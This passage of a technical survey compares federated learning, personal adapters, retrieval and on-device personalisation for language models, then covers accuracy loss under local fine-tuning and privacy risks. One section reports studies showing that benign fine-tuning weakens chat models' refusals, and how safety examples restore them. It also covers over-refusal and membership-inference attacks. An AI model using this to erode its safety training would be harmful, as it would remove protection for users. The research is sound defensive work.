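The most important difference is probably the test set. Cao and colleagues tested each local adapter on notes from its own site, which suits a hospital that will use the model only on its own patients. Sherpa.ai used a common test set, which suits an institution that expects cases from everywhere. A local adapter can be the best choice when tested on its own site's notes but a poor one on a common test set. UT Physicians' adapter, for example, might do poorly at a hospital in Boston.

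Lack of data is a less convincing explanation. MedMCQA has more than 194,000 questions, so each of the five institutions had many thousands, yet federation still added 16 points. In the clinical notes, averaging no longer helped once each site had trained on 960 records.

The studies also differ in the number of averaging rounds. Sherpa.ai's institutions averaged their adapters four times, each after a full pass through the local data, while Cao and colleagues compared local and averaged adapters after a single round. More rounds might have improved federation's results on the notes, especially for relations. For named entities, though, splitting 120 training steps into two rounds lowered the scores slightly.

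Two simple tests would settle much of this. Sherpa.ai could score each single-institution model and the as-is model on held-back examples with that institution's mix of labels. If most of the gap disappeared, federation's advantage would come mainly from correcting a bias that the experiment had introduced. Cao and colleagues could score their local adapters on the i2b2 notes, where they have so far tested only the averaged ones. If the averaged adapter scored higher there but not at UT Physicians, a hospital with plenty of labels would have good reason to keep its own adapter and still contribute a copy to the average for hospitals that have no labelled notes.

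## One language model per user

A phone's owner can supply only one person's writing, unlike a hospital, whose notes cover thousands of patients. Early research on personal language models studied next-word prediction, which phone keyboards use to suggest words. The result that Kulkarni and colleagues cited, in which some participants did better with their own models, comes from this research. In *Salvaging Federated Learning by Local Adaptation*, Yu, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) counted the participants for whom a shared model was worse than one they could train alone.

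### Reddit users who did better alone

Yu and colleagues took one month of posts from 80,000 Reddit users, who each had 150 to 500 posts. They trained a small network on all the users' posts through federated learning, and a separate network from scratch on each user's posts. They tested the networks on the last tenth of each user's posts.

They combined the users' updates in three ways. Plain federated learning averages them. The differentially private version limits the size of each user's update and adds noise. The robust version takes the median of the proposed values for each weight, so a malicious participant can't change the model much.

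| How the server combines updates | Users whose local-only model beat the shared model | Users whose local-only model still won after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 9.22% | 0.04% |
| Average with differential privacy | 21.16% | 1.85% |
| Median | 52.15% | 18.72% |

The protections did damage because they limit the influence of unusual participants, and the users who did better alone were unusual. They tended to write short, simple posts unlike anybody else's, such as "gucci gang gucci gang gucci gang." The other users hardly needed their data. When Yu and colleagues retrained the plain model without the 7,377 users for whom it had worked badly, its mean accuracy went from 20.02% to 20.01%.

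The last column shows what happened when users adapted the shared model to their own posts. Yu and colleagues tried three methods:

- *Fine-tuning* continues training on the user's posts, either for all the weights or for the top layer only.
- *Multi-task learning* adds a penalty for changing weights that matter to the general task. The quantity to minimise is local error + (λ/2)·Σ F_i·(A_i − G_i)², where G_i is a weight in the shared model, A_i is the same weight after adaptation, and F_i estimates how much the shared model's predictions depend on it. This is a pull towards the starting model, as in the linear regression examples, but with a different strength for each weight.
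- *Knowledge distillation* trains the adapted model to predict the user's actual words and also to stay close to the shared model's scores for all the other words.

Retraining only the top layer worked best for the plain model. With differential privacy or the median, the penalty worked better for users whose accuracy was low. On average, adaptation added 2.1 points to each of the two protected models, more than the 1.4 points lost to differential privacy but less than the 2.8 lost to the median.

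The figure of 0.04% is probably too favourable to the shared model. It appears to use whichever method scored best on each user's test posts, which a real user couldn't know in advance. The local-only networks may also have trained badly, because they used a learning rate of 1. Federated training reached only 14.3% accuracy at that rate, compared with 19.3% at a rate of 40.

The 18.72% in the last row is negative transfer. Yu and colleagues suspect that the median excluded these users from the shared model so completely that its weights were a poor starting point.

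### A base model for the task, an adapter for the person

The Reddit networks had 10 million weights and guessed about one word in five. Personalisation now usually starts from a large language model. Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, introduced a method called OPPU, short for One PEFT Per User. (PEFT, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, is the family of methods that includes LoRA.) It has two stages:

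1. The coordinator fine-tunes Llama-2-7B on a task, such as writing headlines, with data from other people. This gives a base model that can do the task but has no information about the new user.
2. Each user trains a new LoRA adapter on their own history.

The tests came from LaMP, a benchmark for personalised language models (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2024). Each item pairs a person's new request with their past records. For instance, a model has to write a title for a paper's abstract as its author would, given that author's earlier abstracts and titles. For the writing tasks, the score is ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the output shares with what the person wrote.

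The main rival is *retrieval*, which leaves the weights alone. A search program finds the past records most similar to the new request and puts them in the prompt. Tan and colleagues tuned a separate base model to use such records, so retrieval had a fair chance. These are their results for the 100 users with the longest histories:

| Task | No personal data | Four retrieved records | Adapter alone | Adapter and four records |
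|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which paper the user cited (accuracy) | 0.659 | 0.691 | 0.683 | 0.723 |
| News category (accuracy) | 0.787 | 0.832 | 0.810 | 0.838 |
| Movie tag (accuracy) | 0.478 | 0.622 | 0.600 | 0.645 |
| Product rating (error in stars, lower is better) | 0.223 | 0.232 | 0.179 | 0.223 |
| News headline (ROUGE-1) | 0.186 | 0.198 | 0.191 | 0.199 |
| Paper title (ROUGE-1) | 0.476 | 0.499 | 0.519 | 0.526 |
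| Tweet paraphrase (ROUGE-1) | 0.527 | 0.562 | 0.539 | 0.581 |

The adapter improved on the base model in every task, and adding it to retrieval always helped, though by only 0.001 for headlines. On its own, it did worse than four retrieved records in five of the seven tasks. One of its two gains over retrieval was small in absolute terms. The rating test had only 112 requests, so the fall in error from 0.223 to 0.179 is a drop from 25 stars in total to 20.

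The adapter is most useful when nothing in the user's history resembles the new request. Tan and colleagues simulated this by keeping only each user's 100 least relevant records. For paper titles, retrieving one record then scored 0.475, no better than using no personal data, while the adapter alone scored 0.493.

### Why nobody trains alone

None of these comparisons includes a language model trained only on the user's data, which is reasonable for the writing tasks. The average user in the title test had 443 papers, or about 80,000 word fragments. As with the clinical notes, that is far too little to train a large language model from scratch, or even to teach a small network to write English.

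The case is weaker for ratings and movie tags, where a simple classifier could learn from the user's past choices, and even a tally of them might do fairly well. In an example from Tan and colleagues, the adapter tags a movie correctly because the user often chose the tag "based on a book", which counting the user's past tags would also have shown. Without such a baseline, it is hard to know how much of the adapter's gain on these tasks required a large language model.

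### Retrieval against fine-tuning

Retrieval did clearly better in a larger comparison. Salemi and Zamani, in *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024, published 2025), trained 37,560 personal adapters for FlanT5-XXL, an 11-billion-weight model. They used ordinary LaMP users, not only the most active ones, and added a task of writing subject lines for a private collection of emails.

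Averaged over seven tasks, retrieval improved on the unpersonalised model by 14.92%, adapters by 1.07%, and the two together by 15.98%. The benefit of retrieval varied widely between tasks. It raised accuracy at identifying citations from 0.502, about the level of guessing, to 0.672, but raised the score for paper titles only from 0.478 to 0.480. Its best results depended on a program that chose a search method for each request. On tweets, each of the three simpler search methods did slightly worse than no retrieval.

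Some of the tasks were poorly suited to the adapters. For citations, the users' histories contained no examples of the task, so the adapters were trained to write abstracts from titles and then tested on choosing between two papers. Their largest gain was on the emails, from 0.335 to 0.343. Salemi and Zamani suggest this is because FlanT5 had probably already seen the public sources of the other datasets, but not the emails. That may be right, but retrieval reached 0.433 on the same emails.

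Salemi and Zamani marked each user as better or worse off after personalisation and left out those whose results didn't change. Overall, the more records a user had, the more likely adapters were to help and the less likely retrieval was, perhaps because the right record is harder to find in a long history. Salemi and Zamani therefore recommend retrieval for new users. Their analysis doesn't show how many records a user needs before adapters beat retrieval, because it counts how many users benefited but doesn't measure by how much.

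Paper titles were an exception, as adapters did not become more helpful when histories grew. Of the 18 users whose results got worse, 17 were not the main author of most papers in their history, so their adapters had been learning other people's style.

### What later tests found

Two studies from 2026 repeated the comparison while testing methods of their own. Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, used Llama-2-7B and the same selection of very active users as Tan and colleagues. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?*, used a newer model, Qwen3-8B. Each cell gives the score for retrieval and then for a personal adapter:

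| Task | Salemi and Zamani | Sui and colleagues | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie tag (accuracy) | 0.430 / 0.360 | 0.552 / 0.619 | 0.381 / 0.425 |
| Product rating (error, lower is better) | 0.264 / 0.301 | 0.216 / 0.181 | 0.615 / 0.347 |
| News headline | 0.203 / 0.178 | 0.198 / 0.216 | 0.165 / 0.152 |
| Paper title | 0.480 / 0.478 | 0.504 / 0.535 | 0.459 / 0.426 |
| Tweet paraphrase | 0.461 / 0.449 | 0.561 / 0.564 | 0.500 / 0.498 |

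Both newer studies reverse the earlier result for tags and ratings, but their results for writing differ. Song and colleagues found that adapters did no better than the unpersonalised model on titles. Sui and colleagues found adapters ahead on every task in the table, though not on news categories, but they retrieved only one record per request. Tan and colleagues had found that retrieving four records raised movie-tag accuracy from 0.587 to 0.622, about the same as the 0.619 that adapters reached in the rerun.

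History length explains only part of the disagreement with Salemi and Zamani. For movie tags, the average history was shorter in OPPU's tests (56 records) than in theirs (87), yet the adapter added 12 points of accuracy in OPPU and almost nothing in theirs. A more likely reason is that OPPU's coordinator had already trained the base model to tag movies, so the adapter could learn what was particular to each user from that user's records. A participant who downloads a general model and trains it on a small history should expect a gain closer to Salemi and Zamani's 1%.

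Personal adapters also learn things that are common to many users. Sui and colleagues compared adapters trained separately for different users and found that 32 directions, 0.8% of those available, accounted for 54% to 68% of the changes in other users' adapters. For news categories, training an adapter on a single record raised accuracy from 0.783 to 0.793, more than half of the gain from the full history (0.801). One record contains little information about a person, so some of this gain was probably general improvement at the task.

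One system learns what users have in common once, from other users' histories, and fits only eight numbers to each new user. It beat full personal adapters, with 4.19 million weights each, on all six tasks. The coordinator needs other people's histories to build the system, but someone with few records of their own seems better off borrowing more from other users and fitting fewer numbers.

### Personalising a model on the phone

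Most of these experiments ran on data-centre hardware. Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, consider it infeasible to train personal adapters on phones for the best on-device models. A high-end phone has 12 to 16 gigabytes of memory for everything it runs. The weights of one typical on-device model take up 3.2 gigabytes even after heavy compression, and training needs far more memory than use. (*Training Specialist LLMs on Your Phone* (2026) explores a way round this by training with forward passes only, the same kind of computation as ordinary use.)

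Augenstein and colleagues at Google generate the adapter instead of training it on the phone. The phone runs examples of the owner's writing through a *hypernetwork*, a network that outputs the weights of another network, in this case a finished LoRA adapter. The coordinator trains the hypernetwork beforehand on many other users. It generates an adapter from some of a user's examples, measures the adapted model's error on that user's other examples, and adjusts the hypernetwork to reduce that error.

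With two small models, generated adapters had the best or nearly the best average ROUGE-1 score on product reviews, Reddit posts and paper titles. They usually beat adapters trained separately for each user. Putting the user's examples in the prompt gave the lowest ROUGE-1 scores, but also the highest probability for the words the user actually wrote. The test provides little evidence about retrieval, because the examples in the prompt represented the user's general style and were not chosen to match each request.

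Augenstein and colleagues expect the method to fail for people unlike anyone in the training data, and think only real fine-tuning would help these people much. The Reddit users with the repetitive posts would be in this group.

### When the base model changes

A LoRA adapter is a correction to one particular set of weights. Suppose a weight in the base model is 2.0 and the best value for the user's history is 2.5, so the adapter learns to add 0.5. The coordinator then releases a better model in which the same weight is 2.4. That weight is off by only 0.1 on its own, but the old adapter raises it to 2.9, which is off by 0.4. If the new model's matrices have different sizes, the old adapter can't be applied.

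App developers have already met this problem on Apple devices. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* describes a toolkit for adapting the language model built into iPhones and Macs. Each adapter belongs to an app rather than a person, and training one requires a Mac with at least 32 gigabytes of memory or a Linux machine with a GPU. Each version of the toolkit matches one version of the built-in model, so developers had to train a separate adapter of about 160 megabytes for every version their customers might have. The system won't load an adapter that doesn't match, which is safer than running it.

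In 2026 Apple dropped the adapters. A developer asked in the forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* about an update for the next operating systems, and Apple replied, "we're no longer supporting adapters as of OS 27". In another thread, *Download link broken for Foundation Models Adaptor Training Toolkit*, Apple's staff pointed developers to Core AI, a framework for running their own choice of model on the device. Developers who supply the model can decide when to replace it, but each customer has to download a whole model instead of a small adapter.

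Replacing the base model would take far more GPU time if every user had an adapter. Salemi and Zamani's experiments took over 10,000 GPU hours, or about 16 minutes per adapter. At that rate, a service with a million users would need roughly 270,000 GPU hours each time it changed the base model. It would also need each user's history again, so the service would have to keep the original records after training.

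Retrieval avoids most of this trouble because the history remains ordinary text that the next model can use. Generated adapters are in between. The coordinator would have to retrain the hypernetwork for the new model, but each phone could then produce a new adapter by running the owner's examples through the hypernetwork once more.

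## What a model loses when fitted to local data

Most of the tests so far scored each personal model on the participant's own kind of data. That score can rise while the model gets worse on other inputs, because fine-tuning changes weights that the model uses for both. A phone owner may never notice, but a hospital may when its patients change or when it passes the model to another hospital. A language model can also lose some of the safety training that the coordinator gave it.

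### How a new output layer disturbs old features

A participant with new labels replaces the output layer with one that has random weights, so the model's first predictions are badly wrong. Ordinary fine-tuning updates the output layer and the features together, and the updates to the features depend on the size of the error and on those random weights. The features therefore change a lot before the output layer has learned anything useful.

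*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) showed why these changes do harm. Training changes the features only along directions that occur in the local examples. The output layer adapts to the changed features, so it gives wrong answers for inputs whose features have stayed the same. The paper calls this *feature distortion*.

A network with a single feature is enough to show what a model loses. The feature is b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and the network outputs v times the feature. The correct output is x₁ + x₂, and the public model's feature is perfect, with b₁ = b₂ = 1, so v should be 1. In the local examples, x₂ is always zero, so local training never changes b₂. If the steps are very small, training keeps v² − b₁² constant and stops when v·b₁ = 1.

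| What the participant trains | v at start | v at end | b₁ at end | Answer for (1, 0) | Answer for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | 3 | 2.85 | 0.35 | 1 | 2.85 |
| Everything at once | 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Output layer first, then everything | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both answers should be 1. A test on local data would find no error in any row, because local data contain only inputs like (1, 0). In the last row, the participant freezes the features until v reaches 1. Training the whole network after that doesn't change the features, because no error remains.

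### Training the output layer first

Kumar and colleagues tested this order on real photographs and drawings. They fine-tuned public models on one kind of image and then tested them both on that kind and on another. In one test, for example, the models learned from sketches and then had to label photographs, paintings and clip art of the same objects. These are the average accuracies, in per cent, over six collections of the familiar kind and ten of the other:

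| What was trained | Familiar kind of image | Other kind of image |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Whole network at once | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Output layer first, then whole network | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Compared with freezing the features, training the whole network at once raised accuracy by two percentage points on familiar images and lowered it by seven on others. The two-stage method avoided this loss and took about as much computing. The difference was largest for models fine-tuned on sketches, whose accuracy on other kinds of picture was 55.5% after training everything at once and 80.7% after training in two stages.

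Stopping training early doesn't solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues used the unfamiliar images to choose when to stop ordinary fine-tuning, which no participant could do. Fine-tuning still reached only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for frozen features.

The evidence for the mechanism is less striking than the evidence for the remedy. In a test on animal images, ordinary fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction but small, so uneven movement may explain only part of the lost accuracy. With the two-stage method, the features hardly moved (0.0011 and 0.0009).

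Freezing the features did worse than full fine-tuning in two of the ten tests, both of which used new images chosen to closely resemble the training images. Freezing can also do worse when the public features are poor. The two-stage method did at least as well as full fine-tuning in all ten tests.

The smallest training set had about 20,000 images, far more than most participants have. With only a handful of examples, many directions in the local data would be left uncovered, so the same distortion could reduce accuracy on the participant's own future data. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Kornblith and others in which training only the output layer sometimes did better than full fine-tuning on familiar data when examples were very scarce. With more than 30 examples per label, full fine-tuning did better on all 11 datasets.

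### Seven datasets with differing participants

In *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, Chen, Ghoukasian and colleagues (2025) tested the remedy in a setting closer to private local training. They gave each participant a shared model and compared ways of fine-tuning it for 15 passes through the local data. They then tested each fine-tuned model on its owner's data and on the other participants' data.

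The shared model came from federated training on the same participants' data, so it was not public in the usual sense. Its output layer was already trained, so the first stage corrected a mismatch between that layer and the local labels, which is a smaller problem than starting from random weights.

In the table, "at once" means training the whole network from the beginning, and "two-stage" means training the output layer first. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

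| Dataset and how participants differ | Own data: at once | Own data: two-stage | Others' data: at once | Others' data: two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-C: type of image damage | 54.5 | 63.6 | 44.2 | 55.4 |
| CIFAR100-C: type of image damage | 20.1 | 32.6 | 14.5 | 25.4 |
| Digit5: source of the digits | 91.2 | 91.2 | 67.9 | 82.8 |
| DomainNet: artistic style | 64.9 | 68.5 | 42.5 | 57.5 |
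| CheXpert: link between sex and diagnosis | 76.2 | 77.6 | 76.3 | 77.5 |
| CelebA: link between sex and hair colour | 90.6 | 93.2 | 73.8 | 83.3 |
| CIFAR-10: mix of labels | 87.2 | 90.2 | 16.7 | 17.7 |

The two-stage method always did better on other participants' data, by 10 to 15 points in five of the seven datasets. It did no worse on the participant's own data and often did better.

The gain on the chest X-rays in CheXpert was small because personal models did as well on the other participant's data as on their own, so there was little loss to prevent. The gain on CIFAR-10 was small because each participant had many examples of a few labels and hardly any of the rest, and changing the order of training can't supply the missing examples. Accuracy on other participants' data stayed below 18%.

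An older method penalizes moving away from the shared weights, like the pull in the linear regression examples. In the five datasets with large gains, it achieved between half and nine-tenths of the two-stage method's improvement on others' data. A participant who already uses such a penalty has less to gain from the two-stage method. Chen and colleagues include neither the as-is model nor a local-only model in these results, so the table compares only ways of fine-tuning.

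They also prove when the method should help, assuming a network with two linear layers and a starting model whose features are already right for every participant. If participants have similar inputs but label them differently, the two-stage model does at least as well as the other model on the combined data after one step of full training. If their inputs also differ, the guarantee holds only when the differences in labelling are below some threshold.

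In practice, the two-stage method kept its advantage on others' data well beyond mild disagreement between participants' labels. Chen and colleagues swapped some of the digit labels differently for each participant. At the highest setting, 50%, accuracy on others' data was 72.3% for the two-stage method and 56.2% for training everything at once. On the participants' own data, the two-stage method was now worse by 0.1 to 1.9 points across the four settings. Participants whose labels mean something different have no reason to prefer the two-stage method if they care only about local accuracy.

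Adapters did worse than the two-stage method in this study. On DomainNet, LoRA reached only about 42% accuracy on local data and 26% on others' data. The comparison is hard to interpret because the adapters ran on a different type of network from the one that apparently produced the two-stage figures.

### Worse results at other hospitals

A study of seven Toronto hospitals, five academic and two community, found losses elsewhere that a better order of training might not have prevented. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) trained networks on the private records of 143,049 patients to predict, every 24 hours, whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks.

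The more community-hospital data the researchers used for fine-tuning, the worse the model did at academic hospitals. The main text reports a consistent decline but not its size. The methods section describes fine-tuning only the final layer. If the researchers did the same here, the features never changed, and the model lost accuracy only because its output layer was fitted to a different group of patients. Community hospitals, for example, admitted more people from nursing homes.

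Models trained at academic hospitals transferred to community hospitals, but not the reverse. Community hospitals still did best with a model pre-trained on community data. Such a model may perform poorly, though, if the hospital shares it with an academic partner or starts to receive the kind of patients that partner treats.

### Better averages, fewer serious lesions found

Even on a hospital's own patients, a model with a higher average score can be worse in some respects. *Persistent Cross-Institutional Domain Shift in Narrow-Band Imaging Classification of Colorectal Lesions* (Nomiya, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of classifying bowel lesions at Hirosaki University Hospital in Japan. The first used models trained at another Japanese hospital, in Sendai, without further training. The second started with a network trained on ImageNet's everyday photographs and fine-tuned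 all of it on Hirosaki's images.

The networks classified small square patches of each image. Local fine-tuning raised overall accuracy from 0.711 to 0.770. Recall, the share of each class that the model labelled correctly, moved in both directions:

| Class | Lesions at Hirosaki | Recall: Sendai models | Recall: locally fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | – | 0.896 | 0.957 |
| Low-grade dysplasia | 257 | 0.204 | 0.654 |
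| High-grade dysplasia | 126 | 0.675 | 0.417 |
| Superficially invasive cancer | 11 | 0.036 | 0.175 |
| Deeply invasive cancer | 8 | 0.301 | 0.160 |

The local model missed more of the high-grade lesions and more of the deeply invasive cancer, where a mistake matters most. This happened because it learned from a different collection, in which harmless-looking lesions were far more common. Forgetting was not the cause, since the model never started from the Sendai weights.

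Part of the fall for high-grade dysplasia comes from correcting the Sendai models' overuse of that label. The published counts show that they gave it to 63% of all lesion patches, although only 38% had high-grade dysplasia. A model that overuses a label will catch most of the true cases. The local model gave the label to 34% of the patches.

The result for deeply invasive cancer rests on eight lesions. Each training run used about five of them, and dividing those into thousands of overlapping patches adds little information. Nomiya and colleagues gave extra weight to the rare classes during training, but this evidently wasn't enough. A hospital in this position should check each class separately before it replaces a model, though it may have too few cases to get a reliable answer.

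### Small language models that got worse at their own task

Fine-tuning can even lower a model's score on the task it is training for. *The Fine-Tuning Trap* describes tests of five small language models on 10,000 mathematics problems. These are the percentages of correct answers to new problems from the same collection:

| Model | Weights | As-is | All weights fine-tuned | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
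| SmolLM2-135M | 135 million | 6.0 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 360 million | 11.5 | 9.2 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 500 million | 25.0 | 35.6 | 36.0 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | 7.0 | 10.4 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-2B | 2 billion | 18.5 | 24.2 | 22.1 |

The two smallest models fell below their starting level after full fine-tuning. The 360-million-weight model also got worse on three other sets of problems, while LoRA improved it on all four. For the smallest model, the differences are too small to mean much.

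The proposed explanation is that a very small model has no spare capacity, so new learning overwrites skills it still needs. This is consistent with the smallest model repeating calculation steps endlessly after full fine-tuning. But each method used only one learning rate, and a lower one might have avoided the damage. The half-billion-weight model also fell from 2.33% to zero on SVAMP, a set of short word problems. Since it solved more than a third of the longer problems in another test, it probably lost marks on SVAMP for the form of its answers, both before and after fine-tuning.

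### Refusals that weaken by accident

Before releasing a chat model, the coordinator usually trains it to refuse harmful requests. A participant who fine-tunes the model for ordinary work can unintentionally weaken those refusals. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) think that most well-intentioned developers probably don't know this has happened. When the fine-tuning is private, the coordinator doesn't know either, because the participant sends back neither the data nor the new weights.

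In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models using only harmless public data, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least ten percentage points.

How much fine-tuning weakened refusals depended heavily on the type of data. Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of general instructions and answers, weakened refusals in 39 of 42 adapter runs on the seven main models, with a median rise of 22 points for each. A collection of programming instructions did so in 15 of 21 runs. Mathematics problems did so in three of 21, all with the same model, and medical exam questions never did. Full fine-tuning did more damage than adapters.

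Narrow tasks are not necessarily safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial losses after LoRA training on the same mathematics problems, including in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had kept its refusals in tests by Cao and colleagues. The studies used different training and measurement methods, and even small changes can alter the outcome. In the larger study, repeating a run with a new random seed changed compliance by up to 26 points. Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuning raised harmful compliance in every case they tried, but one model's measured rate could be 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. A participant who trains and tests only once may therefore get a good result by chance.

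Medical models show the same inconsistency. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), 1.6% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's responses to high-risk medical questions were unsafe, compared with 61.2% for a medical version called UltraMedical and 4.8% for another medical version. Yet *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) describes UltraMedical as consistently safer than the model it came from, and three other medical families as less safe. II-Medical-8B, the best medical model in Sherpa.ai's benchmark, scored 4.50 for safety in *JMedEthicBench* (2026), compared with 5.60 for the general model it came from. A hospital can't assume that medical training makes a model safer, and one safety test isn't enough to show whether it has.

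### How much training it takes

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, varied the number of ordinary examples. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer:

| Model and method | Before | 100 examples | 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 6.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all weights | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 |
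| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 7.3 | 4.5 | 9.1 |

Adapters protected refusals at first, but Llama had lost most of that protection by 5,000 examples. This fits the damage Cao and colleagues found with adapters after 1,600 examples.

The figures for full fine-tuning probably overstate what a careful participant would see. Llama's score on a broad multiple-choice knowledge test fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The training damaged much more than refusals, so a participant would probably notice. With LoRA, the knowledge score fell only to 65.3%, so the weakened refusals would be much easier to miss.

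The amount of damage also depends on what the examples contain. Fraser and colleagues kept the questions in their training data but replaced the answers with ones the model had written itself, and fine-tuning on these did far less harm. The damage therefore comes mainly from the new content or style of the answers, not from training itself. Unfortunately, new content is usually what a participant wants the model to learn.

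### The distinction survives inside the model

A model might stop refusing because it no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or because that distinction has less effect on its answers. Cao and colleagues told these two causes apart with *probes*, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. They fitted the probes to each original model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions.

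At the last word of the request, the probes distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly in all 138 versions. But a few steps later, just before the model begins its answer, the gap between the two kinds of request shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in models with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others.

Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They made a fine-tuned model begin its answers with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", which teaches it nothing about safety. In one case, the share of unsafe answers fell from 59.6% to 2.1%.

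The probes partly detected where the requests came from, because the harmful and harmless requests belonged to different collections. They were less accurate on requests from new sources, where the models with weakened refusals kept a median of 84% of the original gap at the end of the request and the others kept 94%. Probes also can't show whether the model uses the information they detect.

In private fine-tuning, a coordinator could send a probe and a set of test requests along with the weights. The participant could then compare several fine-tuned versions without generating or judging any answers, and without sharing any data. The probe's readings rank versions of one model quite well, but they don't measure the compliance rate and can't be compared between models.

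### Mixing in safety examples

Restoring refusals takes little training, as we would expect if the distinction survives. After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, Guo and colleagues brought unsafe answers back to zero with ten safety examples. After fine-tuning on 5,000 ordinary examples, they did so with 50 safety examples.

Participants can also add safety examples from the start. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), 8.7% of answers were harmful with 500 randomly picked examples, compared with an estimated 58% with none. Choosing the examples carefully reduced this only to 7.8%. Selection made more difference with fewer examples. With 150, the average harmfulness score was 1.19 for carefully chosen examples and 1.48 for random ones, compared with 2.37 without any.

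The kind of example matters more than these results suggest. *DataRx* (2026) reports that a model learning mathematics became less safe when given more examples from BeaverTails, a large safety collection. A few examples from another collection, Aegis, helped considerably, though adding more sometimes undid part of the gain. The earlier study also drew on BeaverTails, but got better results when it used only one type of example, apparently clear refusals. A participant will probably do better with clear refusals than with just any examples labelled "safe".

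The coordinator can also act in advance, by choosing safety-training data unlike the data that participants will later use. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) found that this makes refusals last longer, but the difference in harmfulness was at most about 10%, and the coordinator would have to guess what the later data will look like. Adding more refusal training is not enough. Guo and colleagues trained Llama on about 10,000 refusals, which reduced unsafe answers to zero, but fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples then raised them to 59.6%.

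Too many refusal examples cause the opposite problem, a model that refuses harmless requests. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) expanded the refusal examples for a small Brazilian-Portuguese model to 1,539 without adding general ones, so the share of general data fell from about 49% to 10.6%. Wrongful refusals of harmless requests nearly doubled. When the paper varied the share of general data, the model refused every harmful test request at shares up to 30% and missed one or two at higher shares. Sixteen requests per setting were too few to tell whether the differences between 40%, 50% and 60% were real. A participant who wants to find the right mixture needs a larger test. It also has to include harmless requests that sound dangerous, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test of only harmful requests.

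## What stays private and what does not

The usual reason for training locally is privacy. The records never leave the phone or the hospital, so nobody else can copy or misuse them. This protects participants who also keep the personal model to themselves, but the protection weakens as soon as anyone else can use that model. Local training also doesn't protect the people whose data trained the public model.

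### When the data and the model both stay put

Servia-Rodríguez and colleagues claim that their scheme guarantees that participants' data stays confidential as long as nobody breaks into the device. To recover training data from a model, an attacker needs its weights or at least its answers. An outsider has neither, because the personal model stays on the phone with the data.

Training locally protects privacy less well in a hospital than on a personal phone. A phone's owner can already see everything the personal model trained on, but many staff use a hospital's model, and the patients whose records it trained on can't control who uses it. Someone who can use the model but can't see the records might learn something about a patient, even though no data left the building.

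The participant must also be able to run the model locally. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, warn that the models best at learning from sensitive data are often too large for users' own devices, so people would have to upload their data to a cloud service. Small models have improved a lot since then, but fine-tuning the best of them may still take more memory than a phone has.

### What a personal model can give away

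*Membership inference* is an attempt to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Training usually lowers a model's error more on the records it trains on than on similar new ones. Some records are easy for any model, so the attacker looks for records on which the model does better than a comparable model. The attacker can use the public starting model for this comparison, because anyone can download it.

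The attacker must already have the record, or much of it, but can still learn something private by correctly guessing that it was in the training data. If a psychiatric clinic trained the model, for example, membership shows that the person was a patient there. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) note in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* that membership can reveal where someone received care.

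A participant who sells or publishes the personal model lets others test it without limit. Sharing only the adapter is no safer, since anyone can combine it with the public model. Answering queries without releasing the weights reveals less, especially if the service doesn't return probabilities.

Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, measured the privacy risk on a language model with a billion weights. They scored attacks by AUROC, the probability that an attack ranks a random training record above a random record not used in training. When the attacker could train a comparison model on similar private text, attacks on ordinary fine-tuned models averaged 0.98 or higher. When the attacker had only the public starting model for comparison, attacks averaged 0.88 on text unlike the public data and 0.97 on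 text like it.

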